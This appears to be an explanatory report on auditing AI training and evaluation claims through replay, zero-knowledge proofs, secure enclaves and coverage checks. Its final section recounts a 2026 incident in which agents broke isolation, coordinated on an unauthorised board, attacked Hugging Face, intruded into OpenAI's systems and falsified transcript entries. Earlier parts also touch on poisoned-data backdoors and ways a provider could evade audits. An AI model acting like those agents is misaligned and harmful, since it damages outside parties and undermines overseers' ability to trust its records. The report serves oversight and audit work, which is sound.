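Repeating a training run on different hardware rarely produces exactly the same weights, even if everybody is honest. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. Different types of GPU, the chips labs use to train models,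 add numbers in different orders, and the differences can build up over thousands of training steps.

An auditor can allow for this by accepting results that are close enough, as Proof-of-Learning does, but a trainer could then cheat within that tolerance. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed how to remove the discrepancies instead. The trainer calculates each value more precisely than necessary and then rounds it. When a value is so close to a rounding boundary that another GPU might round it the other way, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. The method reproduced training exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million.

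A simpler method is to give the auditor the same type of GPU and the same software, and to use settings that force every operation into a fixed order. Xia and colleagues reran 2,100 training steps this way on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched to the last bit. The fixed order slows the original training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the whole recording system added 13 to 50 percent to the running time, depending on the length of the texts. Nearly all of that came from the fixed order, while hashing and saving the records added less than 1 percent.

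### ReplayAudit, phase by phase

ReplayAudit, a five-phase audit by Xia and colleagues, uses exact reruns. It is for a client that pays a provider to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on the client's data. The provider trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

1. Before training, the client and the provider fix the starting model, the settings and the sampling rule. The client commits to the dataset with a Merkle root.
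2. During training, the provider produces a salted hash for every step. It covers the state before and after the step, the batch of data, the learning rate (which controls the size of the adjustments), and reported measurements such as the loss. Each record also includes a hash of the previous one. Every few steps, the provider saves a full checkpoint.
3. After the last step, the provider seals the run by publishing one root for all the records and a hash of the final weights. The auditor acknowledges the seal and notes the time.
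4. The first drand beacon value after that time determines which steps the auditor will check.
5. For each chosen step, the provider opens the nearest earlier checkpoint and the data used since then. The auditor reruns the training from that checkpoint and compares every result with the records. A missing opening counts as a failure.

A checkpoint in this system has to contain the weights, the running averages of past gradients, the position in the dataset and the state of the random number generator. If the auditor restored only the weights, an honest rerun would soon diverge from the original run.

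Xia and colleagues tested the system on a 7-billion-parameter model, which they trained for 100 steps, saving a checkpoint every five. They planted a false loss at step 19, a false measurement of the update at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. A random draw selected ten steps, including 35 and 51. The auditor's program accepted the first seven and rejected step 35, then stopped, as designed. The provider had reported that the weights changed by 0 at that step, but the rerun gave about 0.085. When the researchers had the program check steps 19 and 51 in separate tests, it rejected both.

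The audit took about 145 seconds to check eight steps, which seems long when the training took 363 seconds. Much of that time went to reaching those steps, because the program had to replay 34 steps in all. On average, it replays about four steps for each one it checks, and this average does not grow with the length of the run. In a run of a million steps, an auditor could check 299 by replaying about 1,200. If 1 percent of the run's steps were faulty, that would give the auditor a 95 percent chance of checking at least one faulty step.

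Storage would then become the larger problem. A million-step run with a checkpoint every five steps produces 200,000 checkpoints. At 61 megabytes each, as in the 7-billion-parameter test, they would need about 12 terabytes. If the provider had trained all the model's weights instead of a small addition, each checkpoint would be roughly a thousand times larger.

The prototype also left out two parts of the design. The auditor's computer generated the random draw after the seal instead of taking it from the public beacon. The program checked the hash of each batch, but not whether the batch belonged to the dataset committed to by the client's Merkle root. The test therefore shows that the rerun works, but it does not demonstrate the complete link from a committed dataset to a trained model.

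### When the provider's own measurements save time

ReplayAudit can direct most of its checks to steps whose reported measurements look unusual. To find out whether this saves time, Xia and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and calculated how many draws each method would need for a 90 percent chance of selecting a planted fault. They then audited an honest run using those numbers of draws and timed the audits.

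| Planted fault in a 100-step run | Uniform draws and time | Targeted draws and time | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled at 5 steps | 37 draws, 265 s | 12 draws, 135 s | −49% |
| Learning rate quadrupled at 10 steps | 20 draws, 189 s | 6 draws, 63 s | −67% |
| Update skipped at 5 steps | 37 draws, 265 s | 46 draws, 365 s | +38% |

Raising the learning rate makes some steps look unusual, so the targeted method finds them quickly. But none of the five skipped updates looked unusual enough to enter the group that receives most of the checks, so the auditor wasted effort checking that group.

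An auditor could not count on the savings. Xia and colleagues set the number of draws using their knowledge of where the faults were, which a real auditor would not have, and a provider could disguise its tampering by making the measurements look normal. A cautious auditor would therefore plan for the uniform sample.

### Allowing for small differences

Su and colleagues propose OVIG, a system that allows for differences between reruns on different GPUs and tries to measure their size. Before training, someone repeats a short stretch of honest training on various GPUs and records how much the gradients differ. Su and colleagues used ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, and set the permitted range at three times the largest differences between honest runs.

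The provider then trains the model and commits to checkpoints at regular intervals. After a public random value selects some of these intervals, each member of a committee reruns them. Each member uses the same data to calculate the gradient at the end of its own rerun and at the provider's checkpoint, then compares the two weight by weight. The limits apply to the whole spread of differences, so a large change in a small group of weights, which an overall average could hide, would breach the limits for the largest differences.

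Su and colleagues tried this on language, image-recognition and image-generation models. In each test, they tampered with 200 of 1,000 intervals, for example by leaving out a tenth of a batch or altering the input data. The check rejected every tampered interval and no honest one. The differences in the tampered intervals were typically between about 700 and 2.4 million times the permitted level.

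They also simulated a provider that knows OVIG's limits and makes the largest change that stays within them. With no check, this provider could switch 86 of 100 chosen predictions by a language model, but it could not switch any within OVIG's limits. A simpler check on the overall distance between weights, in the style of Proof-of-Learning, became much less reliable as the interval between checkpoints grew. At 2,000 steps, it let through all the manipulations of the language model, while OVIG still blocked them all.

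OVIG needs much less storage because it tolerates long intervals between saved steps. For a run of a million steps that trains 24.9 million weights, Su and colleagues calculate that the provider would have to keep 90.6 tebibytes of evidence if it saved every step, but only 46.5 gibibytes if it saved every 2,000th. Auditing 5 percent of the intervals with a committee of five would add 14.3 percent to the computation, not counting the initial calibration. They estimate that the 2024 method of recording rounding decisions would require 4.75 times as much extra computation as OVIG in the same setting and more than 1,100 times as much storage.

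The perfect detection rate applies only to intervals that the committee opens. A million steps form 500 intervals of 2,000 steps each, and a 5 percent audit opens 25 of them. If the provider cheats in one interval, the committee has a 5 percent chance of opening it. The chance of detection reaches 95 percent only if the provider cheats in about 56 of the 500 intervals. OVIG relies on a financial penalty to compensate for the chance that cheating goes undetected.

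OVIG works across different GPUs and needs far fewer checkpoints than ReplayAudit, but it depends on more assumptions. It assumes that most of the committee is honest and that whoever measured the permitted range was honest too. The range may also be wrong for a new setting. When Su and colleagues calibrated it on mathematics problems and applied it to general instructions, it rejected 1.1 percent of honest intervals. OVIG also does not try to catch deviations too small to show up in the gradients. An auditor who can obtain matching hardware gets a clearer answer from an exact rerun, because any difference counts as a failure.

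### What a passed replay leaves unknown

A passed replay shows that the recorded starting point, data and settings produce the recorded result, exactly or within a tolerance. This is strong evidence about the parts of the run that the auditor repeated, and because those parts are a sample, it also gives some confidence in the rest. If the final hash matches the released model, the auditor also knows that the record belongs to the model people are using.

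None of this shows that the data were safe. Xia and colleagues exclude harmful data that the provider properly committed to from the scope of their audit. When they included such data in a simulation, the audit never caught it, as they expected. If a provider trains on poisoned documents and records them accurately, the auditor's replay would match at every step and reproduce the poisoned model. As few as 250 such documents may be enough to implant a backdoor.

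This matters more for an AI developer than for the companies that ReplayAudit and OVIG are designed for. In both systems, the client supplies the dataset and worries that a contractor will not use it as agreed, which replay can check directly. A developer that trains its own model also chooses the data, so it can follow the procedure perfectly and still use data that it should not have used.

Replay also cannot show where a document came from. The same article has the same hash whether the lab licensed it, scraped it against the publisher's wishes or bought it from a broker. The laws in the EU and California require information about these differences, and an auditor would have to look for it in contracts, download logs and payment records. An auditor also cannot tell from a file of conversations alone whether the people in them agreed to its use.

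Both systems were built to check fine-tuning, and they accept the original weights as given. An auditor could therefore confirm every step of a short fine-tuning run and learn nothing about the far larger dataset used to train the original model. To cover that dataset too, a developer would have to keep records from its first training step. Nobody has yet shown this kind of audit on a training run as large as those at leading labs.

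To rerun any part of the training, the auditor must also see the data and checkpoints. A developer may refuse this access unless it can use a method that avoids the need for it, such as a zero-knowledge proof of training. A record of one run cannot rule out other, undeclared runs.

Replay can make the declared dataset worth searching. Without it, an auditor looking there for pirated books or dangerous instructions may be searching documents that the lab never used. Once replay has linked the dataset to the model, a search of every document provides evidence about the model's training, limited by the sample and by what the search program can recognise.

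## Can a claim be checked without handing over the model or the data?

Replay requires a lab to show its data and checkpoints to an auditor. With a zero-knowledge proof, the lab does the calculation itself and proves to the auditor that it used the committed files and ran the calculation correctly. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the files. These proofs are now fast enough to certify a medium-sized model's score on a test, but far too slow for every step of a large training run. Secure hardware and supervised replay can handle more computation, but they require someone to trust a chip maker or an auditor.

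### A model with two weights

Suppose a lab's model has only two weights, 4 and 1, which the lab wants to keep secret. The model multiplies each of its two inputs by the matching weight and adds the results. The lab claims that the inputs 1 and 2 give an output of 6.

The lab first commits to each weight with a Pedersen commitment, which allows others to do arithmetic on a number they cannot see. Everyone agrees on two base numbers, here 2 and 3, and on a divisor, here 23. To commit to a weight w, the lab picks a random number r, which acts as a salt, and publishes the remainder when 2^w × 3^r is divided by 23. The first weight is 4 and the lab picks r = 3, so it calculates 2^4 × 3^3 = 432 and publishes the remainder, 18. The second weight is 1 and the lab picks r = 1, so it publishes 2 × 3 = 6.

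Multiplying two commitments adds the numbers inside them, so the auditor can run the model on the commitments. The auditor multiplies the first commitment by the square of the second, because the second input is 2. This gives 18 × 6² = 648, which leaves a remainder of 4. If the claim is true, 4 is a commitment to the output, 6, with the random number 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. The lab reveals the 5, and the auditor calculates 2^6 × 3^5 = 15,552. This also leaves a remainder of 4, so the auditor accepts the claim.

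A zero-knowledge proof provides three guarantees. First, an honest lab can always get a true claim accepted, as it did here. Second, a lab with a false claim has only a negligible chance of getting it accepted. In the example, a lab could make a false output pass by trying different values for the last number it reveals, but real systems use numbers hundreds of bits long, which makes this infeasible. Third, the auditor learns nothing except that the claim is true. In the example, the auditor knows that the output is 6, but the weights could also be 2 and 2, or 0 and 3.

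The third guarantee does not protect what the claim itself reveals. If the lab also proved that the inputs 1 and 1 give 5, the auditor could work out both weights. A lab therefore has to consider which questions it answers, and how many, even if every proof is perfect.

### Turning a network into equations

A real network has billions of weights and does more than multiply and add. To prove that the network's output is correct, the lab first quantises the weights by multiplying them by a fixed scale and rounding to whole numbers. It then writes each operation as equations that only the correct result can satisfy.

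Many networks, for example, replace negative numbers with zero. The lab can prove that y is the right result for an input x by proving that y × (y − x) = 0 and that neither y nor y − x is negative. The equation allows only 0 or x, and the other two conditions pick the larger. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, give a similar rule for division. To prove that b is a divided by c, rounded to the nearest whole number, the lab shows that

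2a + c = 2c × b + r, where r is at least 0 and less than 2c

For 18 divided by 5, this is 36 + 5 = 10 × 4 + 1, so b is 4. Earlier systems always rounded down, which is simpler to prove but reduced accuracy from 70.4 to 59.1 percent in one test on an image model.

Some functions, such as exponentials, are awkward to write as equations. For these, the lab proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a public table.

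Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a sum of many products. A method called sumcheck lets an auditor check a very long sum in a few short rounds. Suppose the lab has committed to a table with 3 and 5 in row 0 and 2 and 4 in row 1, and claims that the four numbers add up to 14.

1. The lab states the row totals, 8 and 6, and the auditor checks that they add up to 14.
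2. The auditor picks a random row number, say 10. No such row exists, but both sides can extend the table to it in a straight line. The totals fall by 2 per row, so row 10 must add up to 8 − 20 = −12.
3. The lab states the two entries in row 10, which are −7 and −5, and the auditor checks that they add up to −12.
4. The auditor picks a random column number, say 4. The entries rise by 2 per column, so the value in row 10, column 4 must be −7 + 8 = 1. This value is a weighted sum of the four hidden numbers, so the lab can open it in the same way as the output of the two-weight model.

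If the lab had claimed a sum of 15, it would have had to misstate a row total. The line through the false totals can cross the true line only once, so the total for a random row would almost certainly be wrong too. The lab would then have to misstate an entry in that row, and the final opening would expose it. The auditor picks from about 2^255 numbers, so the lab has practically no chance of going undetected. Each round halves the table, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. The lab also masks the totals with random numbers because the totals would otherwise reveal something about the table.

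### ZkAudit

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used these methods to build ZkAudit, which links a dataset to a model and lets outsiders ask questions about both. The provider publishes a commitment to every training example and uses public randomness to set the order of training. For each batch, it proves that it calculated the gradient and updated the weights correctly. After the last batch, it publishes a commitment to the final weights. An auditor can later send any program. The provider runs it on the committed data and weights and proves that the result is correct.

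A proof can cover the whole dataset, not just a random sample. In a copyright audit, the provider proves that no training image closely resembles the rights holder's image, according to a program that compares their features. Unlike a search for matching hashes, this comparison can catch a slightly altered copy. The audit cost $108 for a set of 1,020 flower photographs, or about 10 cents per image. At that rate, searching a billion images would cost over $100 million.

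Some questions cost much less to answer because a sample is enough. To check whether a film recommender was suppressing a particular film, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated how the film ranked against others. Estimating this to within 5 percentage points took 600 random comparisons and cost 42 cents, while estimating it to within 1 point took 14,979 and cost $10.59.

Training was harder to prove. For an image model with 3.5 million parameters, proving one training step on a single image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the weights. At the highest precision, training with whole numbers reduced accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points on three image datasets.

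Like replay, ZkAudit does not protect against poisoned data. It also reveals the model's architecture, which many AI developers now keep secret. An auditor could send a program that prints the training data, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect a provider to refuse it. The two sides therefore have to agree on which kinds of program are acceptable before the provider commits. Otherwise, the provider could refuse any program whose results would embarrass it.

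### Proving a score with zkLLMPoT

Language models are hundreds of times larger than the models in the ZkAudit tests. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) makes proofs about them practical by leaving out the training and proving only how the finished model performs. The protocol has six steps:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's loss, and the range of scores it will accept. The trainer turns the model's architecture and this measure into a fixed set of equations.
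2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test sequences and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the committed model on the sequences and commits to the score and to the results of every layer.
5. Working back from the last layer to the first, the trainer proves that each layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights.
6. The auditor checks that the proofs for the layers fit together, that the first layer's input is the text it sent, and that the score is in the accepted range.

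Steps 2 and 3 follow the commit-sample-prove order. In step 6, the auditor rebuilds the public tables itself, because a trainer who could choose the tables could change the functions in the network.

The measure can be anything the trainer can calculate from the model's predictions. If a company says it has specialised a model in medicine, the auditor can measure the model's loss on new biomedical text. Liang and colleagues cite earlier research in which such training lowered this loss from 1.32 to 0.99, so a limit of 1.1 would separate the specialised model from the original. The auditor can also compare losses on two groups of texts to test for unfairness, or look for an unusually low loss on one document, which suggests that the model memorised it. To test safety, the auditor can supply refusals to harmful requests and measure the probability the model assigns to them. This is weaker evidence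 than the model's own answers, because a model that assigns a fairly high probability to the auditor's refusal might still write something else.

Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters on one A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU from 2020. Proving took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. Verification took less than half a second in every case. Committing to the weights of the smaller models took another 138 to 206 seconds, but a trainer only has to do this once per model.

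These times are for a single sequence of 512 tokens and cover only the main operations in the network. Liang and colleagues timed each operation on made-up whole numbers, in tables the same size as those in the real models, and added up the times. They estimated some of these times from measurements at other sizes. They do not report a complete proof of a real model's score, which could take longer.

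Even so, the times are low enough for a useful audit. If each of the 10,000 test items in the commit-sample-prove example needed its own proof of this length, proving them all for a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 15 days on one GPU, or under four hours on 100. Leading models are much larger. Proving time grew only 8.3-fold when the model grew 104-fold, but the time to commit to the weights grew almost in proportion to the number of weights. At the reported rate, committing to 400 billion weights would take one such GPU about 14 to 16 hours, assuming it could handle a model of that size.

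The "PoT" in the name stands for "proof of training", but the proof does not show how the trainer produced the weights or what data it used. It would be equally valid if the trainer had copied the model from someone else.

### The cost of proving every training step

Proving the training itself takes much more computation, because each step adds a calculation of the gradients and an update of the weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, which proves each step and combines the proofs into one. The auditor can check the final proof in about a tenth of a second, however many steps it covers. But in an early version of the paper, proving one step for an image network with 10 million parameters took 22 minutes. Liang and colleagues put the later published figure at about 15 minutes. At that speed, a run of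 10,000 steps would take over 100 days to prove.

A different design can be much faster. zkDL takes under a minute per step for a network with 200 million parameters, according to an abstract posted by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2023). But according to Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, neither zkDL nor Kaizen implemented softmax, a function that language models use in every layer. Softmax accounts for more than half of the proving time in zkLLMPoT.

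The most recent comparison is the survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026), which combines published figures with new measurements. It covers VeriLoRA, a system that proves fine-tuning steps of the kind that ReplayAudit reruns. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, the published time is 122 to 249 seconds per step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens of text, one step took 327 seconds to prove and 47 seconds to verify. The run needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has, but it fitted on an 80-gigabyte one. Another system, VFT, takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, but the survey gives no model size for it.

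Proofs take so long partly because GPUs are designed for 8- or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof must also cover every intermediate result, not just the final weights. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which is possible on one GPU only because the system handles one layer at a time.

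At 327 seconds per step, a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take almost four days to prove, and a run of a million steps would take over ten years. With a random challenge, the lab could commit to the state of the model at every step and then prove only 299 steps chosen at random, the usual sample size for catching a lab that cheats in 1 percent of steps. The proofs would then take about 27 hours, even for a million steps. Xia and colleagues list this approach, which they call "commit first, prove later", among the field's open problems. The lab would need a way to make the commitments during training without much extra computation, and would have to store or recreate the data behind them.

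### Secure hardware

An auditor can avoid most of this overhead by trusting a chip. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter what happens inside. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) groups enclaves with cryptographic proofs as "trusted computers" because both can show that an output came from running a stated program on a stated input.

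An enclave provides this evidence through attestation. The chip measures the software loaded into the enclave and signs the result with a secret key that nobody can extract. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses attestation to run a test without showing the model to the auditor or the questions to the developer. The enclave first creates an encryption key, and both sides check from its attestation that it is running the agreed software. The developer then encrypts its model and sends it to the enclave, and the auditor does the same with its test program and questions. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result, with an attestation that includes hashes of the model, the program and the questions. A public log stores this record.

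The developer never sees the questions, so the auditor can reuse them with less risk than in an ordinary test. The auditor would still have to limit how many versions a developer may submit.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the system with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compressing its weights to 4 bits each. Their enclave ran on ordinary processors instead of GPUs and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the GPU price of $0.12. The lower figure in their summary, 21.7 times, is for ordinary processors without an enclave. They expect enclaves that include a GPU to reduce the extra cost to about five times. When they published, enclaves could not span several GPUs, so the largest models would not fit.

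Everyone involved has to trust the hardware manufacturer, in this case Amazon. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break enclaves, so an attestation also identifies the software version, and users can reject versions with known flaws. Running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers makes the result harder to fake, because each person can rely on the manufacturer they trust. But it also makes the model and the questions less safe, since one broken enclave is enough to leak either.

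Enclaves can also check training by sampling. Xia and colleagues describe a system that commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and later reruns randomly chosen parts in an enclave. The system increased training time by 11 to 36 percent. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it had to store 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

### Replay in a sealed room

An auditor can also rerun the calculation on a computer in a sealed room. The lab copies the committed files to a machine with no network connection, and the auditor hashes them to check that they match the commitment. The auditor then reruns the chosen training steps or tests and is allowed to take out only the verdict. This takes little more computation than the original calculation, and the auditor can check the model exactly as it normally runs. For the largest models, though, the room would have to contain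 a large cluster of GPUs, and the lab may be the only party that has one.

The lab has to trust the auditor's staff to keep its secrets. The auditor also has to trust the computer. A lab that supplies the machine could rig it to show the expected answer, so the auditor should bring its own or inspect the lab's. Everyone else has to take the auditor's word for the result. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues argue that often no third party has the necessary expertise and security and is trusted by both sides. If several auditors repeated the work independently, a single honest one could expose a false result, but each additional auditor could also leak the lab's secrets.

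### Proved arithmetic and GPU arithmetic

Zero-knowledge proofs and replay differ in which calculation they check. GPUs mostly run language models with floating-point numbers, and rounding these numbers causes the small differences between honest reruns. Most proofs use whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. The lab therefore proves a claim about a whole-number copy of its model, while customers may use the original.

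The two versions usually perform similarly. In the ZkAudit tests, their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. But models with similar average scores can still give different answers. *Sable* (2026), a proposal for proving a language model's output, points out that one different choice of token changes every token after it. If a lab proves that the copy refuses harmful requests, the original will probably refuse most of them too, but the proof does not guarantee this.

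A lab can close the gap by giving customers the whole-number model. *Sable* takes this approach, requiring the server to run exactly the function that the proof covers. Xia and colleagues report that small language models produce nearly the same output using only 12-bit whole numbers. They also cite the vendor Attestable, which proves the output of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model at 53 tokens per second on one GPU, using 8-bit whole numbers for the matrix multiplications. If this approach works for larger models, the gap may disappear for tests of finished models. It is less clear whether labs could also train models in such formats without losing accuracy.

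The alternative is to prove the floating-point calculation itself, which is extremely slow with existing methods. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) estimates the time needed for a model with 14 billion parameters and 48 blocks of layers. Proving one block for a single token would take about 34 hours in floating point, compared with 95 seconds in whole numbers. Proving all 48 blocks for that token in floating point would take about 67 days.

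In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a way around this in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fraction and a power of two, which a computer stores as whole numbers. To multiply 1.5 × 2³ by 1.25 × 2², for example, it multiplies the fractions to get 1.875 and adds the exponents to get 2⁵. The proof can check these steps and the rounding with about 90 equations. The common 16-bit format has only 65,536 possible values, so a table can list a function's result for each.

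The design saves even more work by proving only a random sample. During training, the lab commits to intermediate results from every layer at every step. The random value that selects which steps and entries to check is revealed only after an auditor signs the last commitment. The lab then reruns those steps on its GPUs and proves that the selected entries are correct. If at least 1 percent of the entries in a table are wrong, a sample of 4,605 has at most about a 1 in 10^20 chance of missing them all. If only 0.01 percent are wrong, the sample has a 37 percent chance of including one, so a small, targeted change could go undetected.

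Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of that cost would come from making the GPUs give the same result every time. They think a working version could be ready in about three years, compared with six to ten years for purpose-built chips.

These figures are estimates for a system that nobody has built and that has 13 known unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving that the gradients were calculated correctly, which nobody has done in GPU arithmetic for a network with even a million parameters. Kaizen did it for a network with 10 million parameters, but in whole-number arithmetic. The design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many leading models are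 mixture-of-experts models trained with reinforcement learning.

Closing the gap would still leave another problem. Xia and colleagues warn that a provider could choose a large model's weights so that it does only the work of a much smaller one, and the proof would still pass. An auditor who cares about a model's abilities therefore needs a proof of its score on fresh questions, not just a proof that a model of the stated size ran correctly.

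### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the methods, using the largest model for which the sources report results.

| Method | Cost | Who sees the secrets | Whom to trust | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score (zkLLMPoT) | 131 seconds per 512-token sequence | Only the lab | Nobody, if the cryptography and checking software are sound | 13 billion parameters, from timings of separate operations |
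| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (VeriLoRA) | 327 seconds per step | Only the lab | As above | 13 billion parameters |
| Proof of GPU arithmetic (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Estimated at 2–10 percent of training cost, plus the proofs | Only the lab | As above, plus whoever monitors the network between the machines | None yet |
| Secure hardware (Attestable Audits) | About 48 times the GPU price | Lab sees the model, auditor sees the questions | The chip maker | 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits |
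| Replay in a sealed room | About the same as the original calculation | The lab and the auditor | The auditor and whoever supplies the computer | 14 billion parameters, in ReplayAudit's reruns outside a sealed room |

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits whose evidence must rest on cryptography alone, and secure hardware where people are willing to trust the chip. For a continuous stream of results, it recommends proving a random sample.

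For a regulator that already has auditors it trusts, replay in a sealed room is currently the best choice because it is inexpensive and checks the model people use. A zero-knowledge proof is worth the expense when the evidence must convince people who would not accept the auditor's word, such as a rival company or a foreign government. A lab does not have to choose between the two methods when it commits. It can publish hashes of its weights and training records now, let an auditor replay a sample, and prove selected claims later, as long as it keeps the files and can prove that the weights in the proof match the published hash.

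## How can an auditor know that the records cover everything?

A random sample is evidence only about the records the auditor drew it from. Suppose the lab that reported 970 refusals in 1,000 tests had run 1,100 tests and left out 100 in which the model complied. Its true refusal rate would be 88 percent, not 97. An auditor who opened all 1,000 records and reran each one would still find nothing wrong, because the missing 100 were never in the tree.

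An auditor has to check coverage, the extent to which the committed records include everything that happened, against something outside the records. For example, election officials count the ballot cards in their boxes, and the search for undeclared nuclear sites relies on satellites and intelligence. An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how well an auditor of an AI developer can estimate coverage without any advance commitments.

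### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

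OpenAI let outsiders examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

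OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not include whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern or how it had arisen in training. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both were out of scope.

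### Who selected the transcripts

OpenAI selected the transcripts for all three visits. During the first, it supplied about 80, then about 200 more when the investigators asked. It had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. On 3 August, the investigators proposed a broader set of data that would make them more confident they had seen everything relevant. They also offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI chose this option because collecting the data would have taken much longer.

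On the second visit, the investigators tested the selection of transcripts by drawing 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three. A more detailed search by OpenAI later found six. OpenAI also repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, about 300 of which clearly concerned the attack, and found the writers of a quarter of those. It estimated that the true share was roughly 30 percent, which means the transcripts the investigators had been using to understand the attack left out most of it.

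OpenAI then invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it used a simple search for every test run by the two models that mentioned the main message board. The investigators drew another 100 random messages from the board and looked for the writer of each in the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts. They found the exact action that wrote 93 of the messages, identified a likely writer for six more, and could not trace the last one. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their final set produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contain a little over 90 percent of it because some end early and others have gaps.

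If one message in a sample of 100 has no known writer, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that other agents wrote at most about 4.7 percent of the messages, or roughly 3,000 of the 63,000 on the board. If the auditor counts all seven messages that the investigators could not match to an action, the share missing from the transcripts could be as high as 13 percent. That is still a good result for an investigation that began with less than a third of the relevant activity.

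This test of coverage worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. An auditor can use the same method wherever one system leaves traces in another, for example by drawing random entries from a billing system and asking for the matching test transcripts. But an agent that joined the attack without using the main board could be missing from both records, and the test would not reveal it. The investigators found that agents had also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 percent of the unauthorised messages sent through the same internal system. This estimate was consistent with what the investigators saw, but they did not check it carefully.

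### What the investigators could not confirm

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. But the investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could only request data. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

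They also could not use replay, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted an internal research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. According to OpenAI, its own researchers could not use the model either. If the encrypted weights still exist, OpenAI could publish a hash of them now, so that an auditor who later gained access could check that the model was the same one.

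The agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious tests among the false entries, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or edited messages on the board, but could not rule that out either. OpenAI made the copy of the board on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained enough control over its systems to make such changes feasible.

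Even a complete set of transcripts would have been too long for three people to read, since most ran to many millions of tokens. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that had taken part in the attack, and they say they might not have noticed if it had misled them. An auditor who needs an AI model to read the records should use one that is not under investigation, preferably from another developer, and check a random sample of its conclusions by hand.

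OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. According to that report, the company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope.

### Why nobody could prove completeness afterwards

OpenAI had not committed to its logs as it wrote them, so critics of the investigation argue that no later work could prove that the transcripts were complete or that nobody had changed them. A hash published in August would have shown only that the files had not changed since August. On this view, the investigators established what had probably happened, but a proper audit trail would have let them verify it.

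Some critics also object that OpenAI set the scope, could redact the report and would decide whether to invite outsiders again. Wijk and colleagues say they were aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from allowing future investigations, and that this affected judgment calls in the drafting. They stand by their conclusions.

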